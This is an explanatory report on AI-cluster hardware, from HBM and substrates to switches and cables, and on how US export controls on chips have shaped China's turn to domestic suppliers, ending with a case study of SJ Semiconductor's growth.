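# US chip export controls and China's shift to domestic circuit boards, substrates and interconnects for AI clusters

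## How an AI cluster is built, from the processor to the network

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI processors, the memory they use and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have turned to domestic processors, which they mount on Chinese circuit boards and join into very large clusters with Chinese networking parts. An AI cluster is a group of processors, from a few dozen to many thousands, that work together to train or run a model. These processors are called accelerators because they speed up the arithmetic of AI models; examples are Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each accelerator depends on a good deal of lesser-known hardware, and a country needs all of it to build clusters on its own.

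### Why accelerators have to exchange data

A large language model does not fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that holding the model takes at least 13 H100s, allowing for memory that the software keeps in reserve. It estimates that training the model in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100s, close to the 16,000 or more that Meta reports having used.

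Once a model is spread over many chips, intermediate results have to travel between them. Engineers divide the work in several ways, often all at once:

- Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a full copy of the model and different training examples. The groups then average their corrections.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group some of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next.
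- Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation within a layer, so that the accelerators must combine partial results again and again.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". Different accelerators hold different experts, and the data goes to wherever the chosen ones are.

Tensor and expert parallelism ask most of the links, because the next calculation usually cannot start until the exchange is over.

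A worked example from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives an idea of the stakes. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, imagine a system in which each accelerator holds one expert and handles 32 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The model represents a token as about 7,000 numbers and sends it to nine experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so each accelerator has to move

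32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes.

This exchange takes 121 microseconds over a network card that carries 50 gigabytes a second (GB/s). It takes 6.7 microseconds within Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which gives each accelerator 900 GB/s in each direction. If the accelerator has 20 microseconds of arithmetic it can do during the exchange, it sits idle for about 100 microseconds when using the network card. The rack's faster link delivers the data before the arithmetic is finished.

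The delay recurs in each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers. Zhao and colleagues count two exchanges per layer because they run two batches in alternation to keep the chips busy. These delays set a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens a second for each user on the slow system and about 1,200 on the fast one. With long prompts, the arithmetic often takes longer than the exchange, so a faster link helps much less.

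The links in this example belong to different kinds of network. A scale-up network joins accelerators so tightly that they work like one machine. A scale-out network connects these groups over an ordinary data-centre network, which can reach many thousands of accelerators but gives each of them less bandwidth and less predictable delays. Xu and colleagues estimate that tensor and expert parallelism need roughly 100 to 500 GB/s per accelerator. A current scale-out adapter reaches 100 GB/s per port, and several accelerators may have to share it. Designers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the scale-up group. A network counts as scale-up if it sustains the speed the work requires, regardless of how many chips it connects. A group of accelerators on one scale-up network, often across many racks, is called a supernode, or a SuperPoD in Huawei's products.

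### From the die to the edge of the package

Each of those 7,000 numbers travels from one accelerator to another, starting on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. Factories print the circuits onto silicon wafers with light, layer by layer, and very few companies can use the finest processes. IPC, a trade association of circuit-board makers, studied the supply chain in 2021. According to the summary in 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging, an entry-level plant cost about $15 billion, and TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea were the companies then producing chips at 7 nanometres and introducing a 5-nanometre process.

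Large processors are also hard to make as a single die, because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once and larger dies are more likely to contain a fatal defect. Designers now therefore split a processor into several dies and join them in the package. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (Van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) puts the silicon area in a current AI processor package at three or more times that of a single exposure.

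The die has little room to store data, so our number will probably spend time in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it goes anywhere else. HBM consists of ordinary memory chips, ground to a thickness of 30 to 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) according to TrendForce, a market-research firm, and stacked beside the processor. Copper wires called through-silicon vias run vertically through the stack, and tiny solder joints connect each chip to the next. HBM's advantage is that it can move data over many lines at once. Each stack has 1,024 data lines in the HBM3 generation and 2,048 in HBM4, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Nvidia's 2026 Rubin accelerator has eight HBM4 stacks, which together supply it with up to 22 terabytes a second.

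Each added layer makes a stack more likely to fail. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99% chance of working, about 89% of stacks work; at 97%, only about 69% do. Heat also has to escape upwards through all the layers, which *The Memory Triopoly*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, ranks alongside yield as a problem. Only Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron make HBM in quantity for the leading accelerators. HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard server memory, according to an estimate in SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, and accounts for half or more of the manufacturing cost of an H100.

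Thousands of wires connect the die to its memory, too many for a circuit board or even a substrate. They run through an interposer, a wiring layer under both chips. The classic interposer is a thin slab of silicon with copper lines, while newer designs set small silicon bridges into a cheaper material. Van Eisden and colleagues cite bridge wiring finer than one micron. Silicon interposers are expensive because they are made in chip factories and few large ones fit on a wafer. Assembling dies, memory and interposer into one unit is called advanced packaging, and the best-known version is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

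To send the number to another accelerator, circuits on the die turn it into a rapid stream of pulses. The pulses pass down through the interposer into the substrate, the small, dense wiring layer at the bottom of the package. The substrate spreads the chip's fine contacts out to a spacing that a circuit board can match. Large processors use a type of substrate called FC-BGA (flip-chip ball grid array).

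Manufacturers start an FC-BGA substrate from a stiff core of glass fibre and resin with copper on both faces. They press an insulating film onto it, drill holes through the film with a laser, clean out the residue, pattern the wiring with light and plate it with copper. They repeat these steps for each further layer. The film is ABF, and nearly all of it comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Van Eisden and colleagues report that lines on current substrates are about 9 microns wide, with gaps of 12 microns. The traditional minimum for a circuit board is about 75 microns, or 3 thousandths of an inch, according to Dunn (2023) in *What Are Ultra HDI and Package Substrates?*

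Large substrates warp during soldering because silicon expands much less with heat than resin and copper do, and some of the package's joints then fail to form. According to a packaging roadmap from IEEE EPS, an engineers' society, stress from warpage is the largest contributor to packaging failures. The problem grows with area, and the package of Nvidia's GB200 already measures 81 by 75 millimetres, according to I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom*. Reducing signal loss creates another problem. Fast signals run along the surface of a copper line and lose energy where it is rough, but the insulating film grips smooth copper less well, so the layers may separate. IPC's study estimated that entering the advanced substrate business takes $1 billion and more than 1,000 workers, and that the leaders' know-how is over 20 years ahead of North America's.

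### Across the board, through a switch and down a cable

Solder balls carry the signal from the substrate to the printed circuit board (PCB), the larger panel that holds the packaged chips and wires them together. Board makers buy copper-clad laminate, a sheet of resin and glass cloth with copper foil on its faces. They etch the wiring into the foil and press many such layers into one board. TrendForce's *China’s PCB Makers Post Record-High Investment on AI Demand* (2026) cites figures of 14 to 24 layers for conventional servers and 20 to 30 or more for AI servers. The layers have to line up because the holes that connect them pass through the stack, and an error in one layer can ruin the whole board.

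The choice of laminate matters as much as the layer count. Resin and glass absorb part of a signal's energy, and more of it at higher frequencies. The IEEE EPS roadmap shows the data rate between package and board in high-performance systems rising from 56 to 224 gigabits a second. At such speeds a board made of ordinary laminate may lose the signal within a short distance, so AI boards need special low-loss resin, glass and foil.

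Accelerators can be wired directly to one another if there are only a few of them. Joining every pair of eight accelerators takes 28 links, but joining every pair of 72 takes 2,556. Beyond a single board or box, designers use switch chips, which take in data on one port and send it out on the port that leads to the right accelerator. A switch chip is itself a large die on its own substrate. Fitting many very fast ports onto it is hard, and the number of ports limits how many accelerators one layer of switches can join. Larger groups need a second layer. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, data leaves through a switch chip on the accelerators' own board and crosses another in a separate rack (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*).

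The signal goes from the switch through a connector into a cable. Copper is the first choice for short distances. According to the research firm LightCounting, Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators through 18 switch chips and 5,184 copper cables. Slides from the Hot Chips conference show the switches in the middle of the rack, with accelerators above and below, which keeps the cables short. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that optical parts for the same job would have drawn 20 kilowatts.

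At 200 gigabits a second per lane, a plain copper cable cannot cover the usual distance between racks unless extra chips restore the signal along the way, and those chips use power and add delay. The alternative is optical fibre with a transceiver at each end, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. The module contains lasers, light detectors and the chips that drive them, and its makers must align the optics very precisely with the fibre. Xu and colleagues cite failure rates for optical cables up to a hundred times those of short copper ones. Such faults can stop a whole job. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, a count repeated in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

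At the far end, the number passes through the same parts in reverse order and reaches another die. Bandwidth falls sharply with distance. A Rubin accelerator exchanges up to 22 terabytes a second with its own memory and, by Nvidia's figures, 1.8 terabytes a second in each direction with the other accelerators in its rack. A current scale-out port carries 0.1 terabytes a second.

### Who led each layer before 2022

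IPC's summary of its 2021 study, in SMT007 Magazine, describes companies headquartered in Asia as leaders across the semiconductor supply chain. American companies designed most of the accelerators and many of the switch chips, but depended on Taiwanese factories to make them. Samsung dominated HBM by 2016 and SK hynix was struggling to sell its product, according to *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix*. The last five rows of the table are based on where the best-known suppliers and factories are located, which is a rougher guide than a market survey.

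| Layer | Made from | Leading countries before 2022 | Prominent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Silicon wafer | United States (design); Taiwan and South Korea (manufacture) | Nvidia, AMD; TSMC, Samsung |
| HBM | Stacked memory chips | South Korea | Samsung, SK hynix |
| Advanced packaging | Silicon interposer, solder joints | Taiwan | TSMC, ASE |
| Substrate (FC-BGA) | Glass-fibre core, ABF, copper | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Unimicron, Nan Ya; Ibiden, Shinko; SEMCO |
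| Circuit board | Laminate, copper | Mainland China by output; Taiwan and Japan also strong | WUS, Shennan; Unimicron; Ibiden |
| Copper-clad laminate | Resin, glass cloth, copper foil | Japan and Taiwan in high-speed grades; mainland China in ordinary ones | Panasonic; Elite Material; Kingboard, Shengyi |
| Switch chip | Silicon die on its own substrate | United States (design); Taiwan (manufacture) | Broadcom, Nvidia; TSMC |
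| Optical transceiver | Lasers, detectors, driver chips | United States and mainland China | II-VI; InnoLight |
| Connector and copper cable | Copper alloys, plastics | United States | Amphenol, Molex |

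## What the US rules restrict, and what they leave open

US export controls usually require exporters to get a licence rather than ban a product outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, can require a licence for a product described in its Commerce Control List, for any export to a particular buyer, or for a particular use, such as building a supercomputer in China. Accelerators now face all three kinds of requirement. Most boards, substrates and network parts need a licence only for certain buyers or uses.

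### Huawei and the reach of US law

BIS began by restricting a buyer, Huawei, which it added to the Entity List in May 2019. Exports to organisations on this list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Suppliers therefore needed a licence to send Huawei anything covered by US export law, even a connector. But the law did not generally cover chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's own designs, even though TSMC used American machines to make them.

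BIS closed this gap in 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made abroad with certain American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls then applied to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that year.

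Restrictions that apply only to named companies are easy to sidestep. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. BIS (2025) then suspended this change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless BIS renews it.

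### From link speed to arithmetic

In October 2022 BIS moved from named buyers to China as a whole. Its new list entry, 3A090, covered a chip only if the chip reached two thresholds at once:

- The chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- The chip could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, not counting memory and adding both directions together.

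Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992 either way. Its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. BIS evidently set its thresholds so that they would just cover this chip.

The link threshold suited a rule aimed at large clusters. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by staying below one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links cut to 400 GB/s. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. Their links still carried 200 GB/s each way, within the range that Xu and colleagues estimate for the heaviest exchanges. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800.

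BIS dropped the link threshold a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The product of speed and bit length was now called total processing performance (TPP), and a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. Under that rule alone, makers could have sold many small chips, each just under the limit, for buyers to join together. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so designers cannot lower the density by adding older silicon. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

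A second paragraph of the entry covers weaker data-centre chips, those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new terms took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the licence requirement for all of China.

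Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is just below the second paragraph's limits on both TPP and density. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its die of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Because BIS no longer measured link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100. It also fitted faster memory than the H100 has. The H20 therefore had faster links than Nvidia's earlier chips for China, but less computing power.

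### Loose memory and borrowed factories

Restrictions on finished accelerators left Chinese companies free to design their own, provided they could get memory and have the chips made. BIS restricted memory in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) controls high-bandwidth memory stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. An HBM3 stack supplies about 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre. Every stack then in production exceeded the limit. New foreign direct product rules extended the control to stacks made in South Korea.

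The US limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to memory sold on its own. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the processor's rating determines whether the whole package needs a licence. The H20, which contains HBM3, therefore remained legal to sell to China after BIS blocked sales of separate HBM3 stacks.

The same December 2024 package also imposed China-wide controls on equipment for advanced packaging and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The US had required licences for machines that make advanced chips since 2022, and had persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their own controls. These measures also depend partly on which companies are listed. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's work on HBM, was still unlisted in September 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the company could buy American chip-making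 tools.

Chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through shell companies and intermediary design firms, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC could not easily detect this, because a design firm can order dies without revealing what product they are for. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry rule. The rule requires a factory that makes a logic chip on a 16-nanometre process or better to presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip.

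The factory can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or has a recognised authorisation. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, while many phone and car chips are well below the limit. Counting transistors at the packaging stage is harder to cheat than asking the customer, because several dies that look unrestricted on their own may end up in one processor.

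### The H20 letter and the H200 licences

BIS restricted the H20 through a letter to Nvidia in April 2025 and never amended entry 3A090 to cover it. Such letters let BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS was again using interconnect bandwidth, which it had stopped measuring in 2023, and was now using memory bandwidth too. It published no number, so the H20's own specifications served as the limit.

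BIS soon eased the restriction, approving sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in August 2025 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

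The H200 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS names, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

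An exporter has to meet several further conditions:

- American customers must not face delays, and production for China must not take factory capacity from chips for US users.
- Total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers in the same product. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, up to 300,000 could go to China.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States must test samples from every shipment there before it leaves.
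- The buyer must screen its users and keep military ones out, including those who rent the chips over the internet.

BIS does not cap the chip's link speed, but the exporter must report it and the laboratory must verify it. A Chinese buyer with a licence therefore gets the H200 with its full link speed of 900 GB/s. The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' units outside China and Macau. The number of H200s China receives also depends on Beijing, which has limited purchases of Nvidia chips.

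The table compares Nvidia's main chips on the quantities that BIS has measured. The TPP figures follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2022 |
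| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Licence since April 2025; sales approved in August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

All these controls concern where a chip goes. A Chinese company could still rent forbidden chips in Malaysia, for example, and use them from Beijing. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

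The Biden administration had tried to deal with third countries through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into tiers. Most countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end accelerators, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether they still needed licences, under an older requirement, to supply Chinese companies' units abroad. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that they did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The guidance also let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they had (BIS, 2026).

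The present rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and puts a control on remote use in its place. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total. The 790 million quota divided by 50,000 chips gives about 15,800 TPP each, which is also the H100's rating, so the limit is

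12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The same calculation gives about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The threshold allows enough chips to run models but too few to train large ones quickly. By Xu and colleagues' estimates, 760 H100s could run more than 50 copies of Llama 3.1 405B but would need about four years to train it, even if no time were lost.

BIS closed some ways round the limit. Data centres that share work over a network as one system count together. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later provides Chinese customers with more than the threshold. Exporters cannot use the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Operators that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products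 for shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, so a customer can apparently stay below it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected sites. The rule also covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, not domestic US sales of chips. *No Red Flags*, a December 2026 analysis of the rule by Nanos, Patel and Sherman, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

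BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS also tightened the foundry rule for designers that are based in countries where AI chips require a licence, or owned by companies there. These designers have fewer ways to show that their product is harmless, so a factory or packaging company is more likely to need a licence to deliver it.

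### Boards, substrates and network parts

None of these rules sets a threshold for circuit boards, laminates or package substrates. No entry in the Commerce Control List describes ordinary commercial versions of them, or the ABF film used in large substrates. The list does use the word "substrate", but for slices of semiconductor crystal such as silicon carbide. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted "materials and intermediates" among the parts of the chip supply chain still open to China, and the November 2026 rule did not add controls on them.

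A board comes under control when someone mounts a restricted chip on it. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain an accelerator above the limits of 3A090. A supplier can therefore usually send a bare server board to an ordinary buyer in Shenzhen without a licence, but needs one if the board carries eight H100s. Since 2023 the control list has also had paragraphs, marked ".z", for products that fall under another entry but contain such a chip. Without them, an exporter could have classified an AI server as encryption equipment, for instance.

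Network parts are more complicated because the control list covers them in several chapters. A switch chip moves data and does little arithmetic, so 3A090 does not cover it. In October 2022 BIS also created a much weaker entry, 3A991.p, for chips that either perform at least 8 trillion operations a second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) or exchange at least 150 GB/s with other chips. A current data-centre switch chip can carry 6,400 GB/s in each direction, far above the second threshold. However, this entry does not require a licence for sales to an ordinary civilian buyer in China.

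BIS requires a licence for chips and computers under many of its less restrictive entries, including 3A991, if the exporter knows that they are for a supercomputer in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that delivers 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and roughly 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. An exporter may therefore need a licence to sell switch chips for a large AI cluster in China, even though it could sell the same chips to a Chinese telephone company without one. The rule does not cover plain cables or bare boards.

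Finished Ethernet switches and optical transceivers generally fall under telecommunications entries that require no licence for civilian buyers in China, though switches that encrypt traffic must meet further rules. An older entry, 4A003.g, does require a licence for network equipment specially designed to pool the performance of separate computers over external links faster than 2 GB/s. It does not cover passive parts, network adapters or the wiring inside a machine. A switch that joins racks into a supernode comes closer to that description than an Ethernet switch does, so its status depends on how it is designed.

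| Layer | Licence for any buyer in China? | Other cases that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Yes, above the 3A090 limits | Large-scale remote use by Chinese companies |
| HBM | Yes, if sold loose | Inside a package, the processor's rating decides |
| Advanced chips made abroad for Chinese designers | Yes, unless the factory overcomes the presumption | Listed buyers |
| Advanced packaging | Yes, for specified equipment | Listed buyers |
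| Assembled board or server | Yes, if it carries a restricted chip | Listed buyers; supercomputers |
| Substrate and ABF | No | Listed buyers |
| Bare circuit board and laminate | Generally no | Listed buyers |
| Switch chip | Generally no | Listed or military buyers; supercomputers |
| Finished switch | Generally no, except equipment built to pool computers | Listed or military buyers |
| Optical transceiver | Generally no | Listed or military buyers |
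| Copper cable and connector | Generally no | Listed buyers |

Because Huawei is a listed buyer, selling it any part in the table requires a licence if the part falls under US law. An American connector does, but a Japanese insulating film or a Taiwanese substrate does only if it contains enough controlled American content or a foreign direct product rule reaches it. Huawei can therefore lose access to an American switch chip and still buy a foreign laminate. Chinese companies that are not on the list can usually buy both, and US law gives them a direct reason to replace their accelerators but little immediate reason to replace their boards.

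## The view that the controls strengthen Chinese suppliers

A Chinese cloud company can still buy American switch chips and Japanese laminate. But it has watched other Chinese companies lose such suppliers, sometimes overnight, and critics of the controls think this experience matters more than the wording of the rules. They argue that Washington is building up the very industry it wants to hold back. The argument has five steps:

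1. A cut-off, or the threat of one, makes foreign supply risky.
2. Chinese buyers therefore accept domestic parts, even if these are worse or cost more.
3. The orders bring domestic suppliers revenue and practice.
4. The suppliers improve.
5. Foreign sellers lose the Chinese market, and the US government loses the leverage that their sales gave it.

The US export controls protect young Chinese suppliers much as an import ban would, but Beijing would have had to impose a ban on its own reluctant companies.

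### Money without customers

That reluctance is central to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which covers events up to January 2026. Beijing began its largest push for a domestic chip industry in 2014 and 2015, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. It wanted Chinese factories to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by the end of 2025, but they met about 30%. Foreign chips were generally better, so Chinese companies kept buying them despite the government's urging.

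On this view, the controls brought Chinese suppliers customers, which the money could not do. A factory planning a better product two years ahead needs some assurance that anyone will buy it, and buyers who fear losing their foreign supplier can provide that. CSIS cites the example of Chinese makers of chipmaking machines, which had only 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened but raised their share from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. CSIS acknowledges that the gains are probably in machines for older kinds of chip. American toolmakers' sales to China have often kept growing too, though more slowly than if Chinese factories were not replacing American equipment.

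Even Chinese companies that no rule covers have reason to worry. The US added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's 2026 paper *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Many of the later additions concerned exports to Russia rather than AI, but they may still worry Chinese purchasing managers. According to the same paper, when the US restricted chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software developers and still treated the matter as urgent after the restriction ended. If this is typical, Washington cannot undo a control's effect by lifting it.

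The critics' best-known example is Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Nvidia had sold China hundreds of thousands of H20s before BIS restricted the chip. *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that Chinese officials concluded from this that Washington might also cut off the H200 if Chinese developers came to depend on it. By mid-May 2026 the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but no chips had been sold because Beijing objected.

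Software makes it harder over time for Chinese companies to return to Nvidia. Most Chinese developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to another chip takes a lot of work. Once a company has done that work for Huawei's Ascend chips, it has less reason to go back. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips would have weakened the incentive to do that work.

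### Nvidia's figures and Nvidia's interest

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a vocal proponent of this view. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reported that in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Joe Biden's presidency. In remarks carried by DW, Huang said Chinese companies that could not get the best chips would use the "second best". By 2026 he put Nvidia's share at zero and said the policy had "already largely backfired", according to *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* in Tom's Hardware.

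Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that it took a $5.5 billion charge over the H20 and that Huang expected the Chinese market to reach about $50 billion within two or three years. The market shares are also less certain than they seem. Haitong Securities estimated that Nvidia still had about 70% of the market in 2024 and Huawei 25%. The CSIS localisation paper cites a projection that Chinese chips would take half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, which seems to assume that foreign companies would keep selling there. Huang's figure of zero must refer to new sales, since Chinese companies still run Nvidia chips they bought earlier and rent others abroad.

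Huang may still be right about the direction. Researchers who don't sell chips have reached similar conclusions. For example, *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, describes Huawei as more innovative now than before the US restrictions. Huawei's rotating chairman has publicly thanked the US for its sanctions, according to a press report cited in ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs* (2026). The chairman's thanks are weak evidence, because Huawei would be unlikely to say so if the sanctions were working.

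### Huawei's engineers at SJ Semiconductor

A packaging company in Jiangyin, in eastern China, illustrates the steps in more detail. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, Huawei lost access to both TSMC's chip manufacturing and its CoWoS packaging. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make some of the dies, but Huawei still needed a company to assemble them.

SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging firm, founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014. The company was competent before Huawei needed it, and by 2016 it had qualified as a supplier to Qualcomm, adding the tiny metal bumps that connect a chip to its package (TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026)). BIS put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC sold its stake the next year. In 2022, only 5.3% of the company's revenue came from putting several dies into one package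 (The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026)).

Around the end of that year, Huawei's chip-design unit, HiSilicon, sent what one executive called "an elite task force" to Jiangyin to improve packaging for Huawei's AI processors. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, published around the end of 2024, reported that SJ Semiconductor could by then offer a usable alternative to TSMC's process, with a peak capacity about a tenth as large. The article's sources are unnamed, and neither Huawei nor SJ Semiconductor responded to questions, but SJ Semiconductor's accounts are consistent with the report. The table uses figures from the company's 2026 stock-market listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书*.

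| Million yuan, unless marked | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,633 | 3,038 | 4,705 | 3,178 |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 41% | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| Net profit | −329 | 34 | 214 | 435 |
| Spending on plant and other long-term assets | 1,837 | 3,973 | 4,368 | 2,125 |

SJ Semiconductor's largest customer was the same from 2022 to 2024, according to TrendForce. Its purchases rose from about 660 million yuan to 3.46 billion over those years, and the increase accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the company's growth. SJ Semiconductor does not name the customer, which is probably Huawei, though this is unconfirmed. The company's multi-chip packaging sales grew from under 90 million yuan in all of 2022 to nearly 1.8 billion in the first half of 2025.

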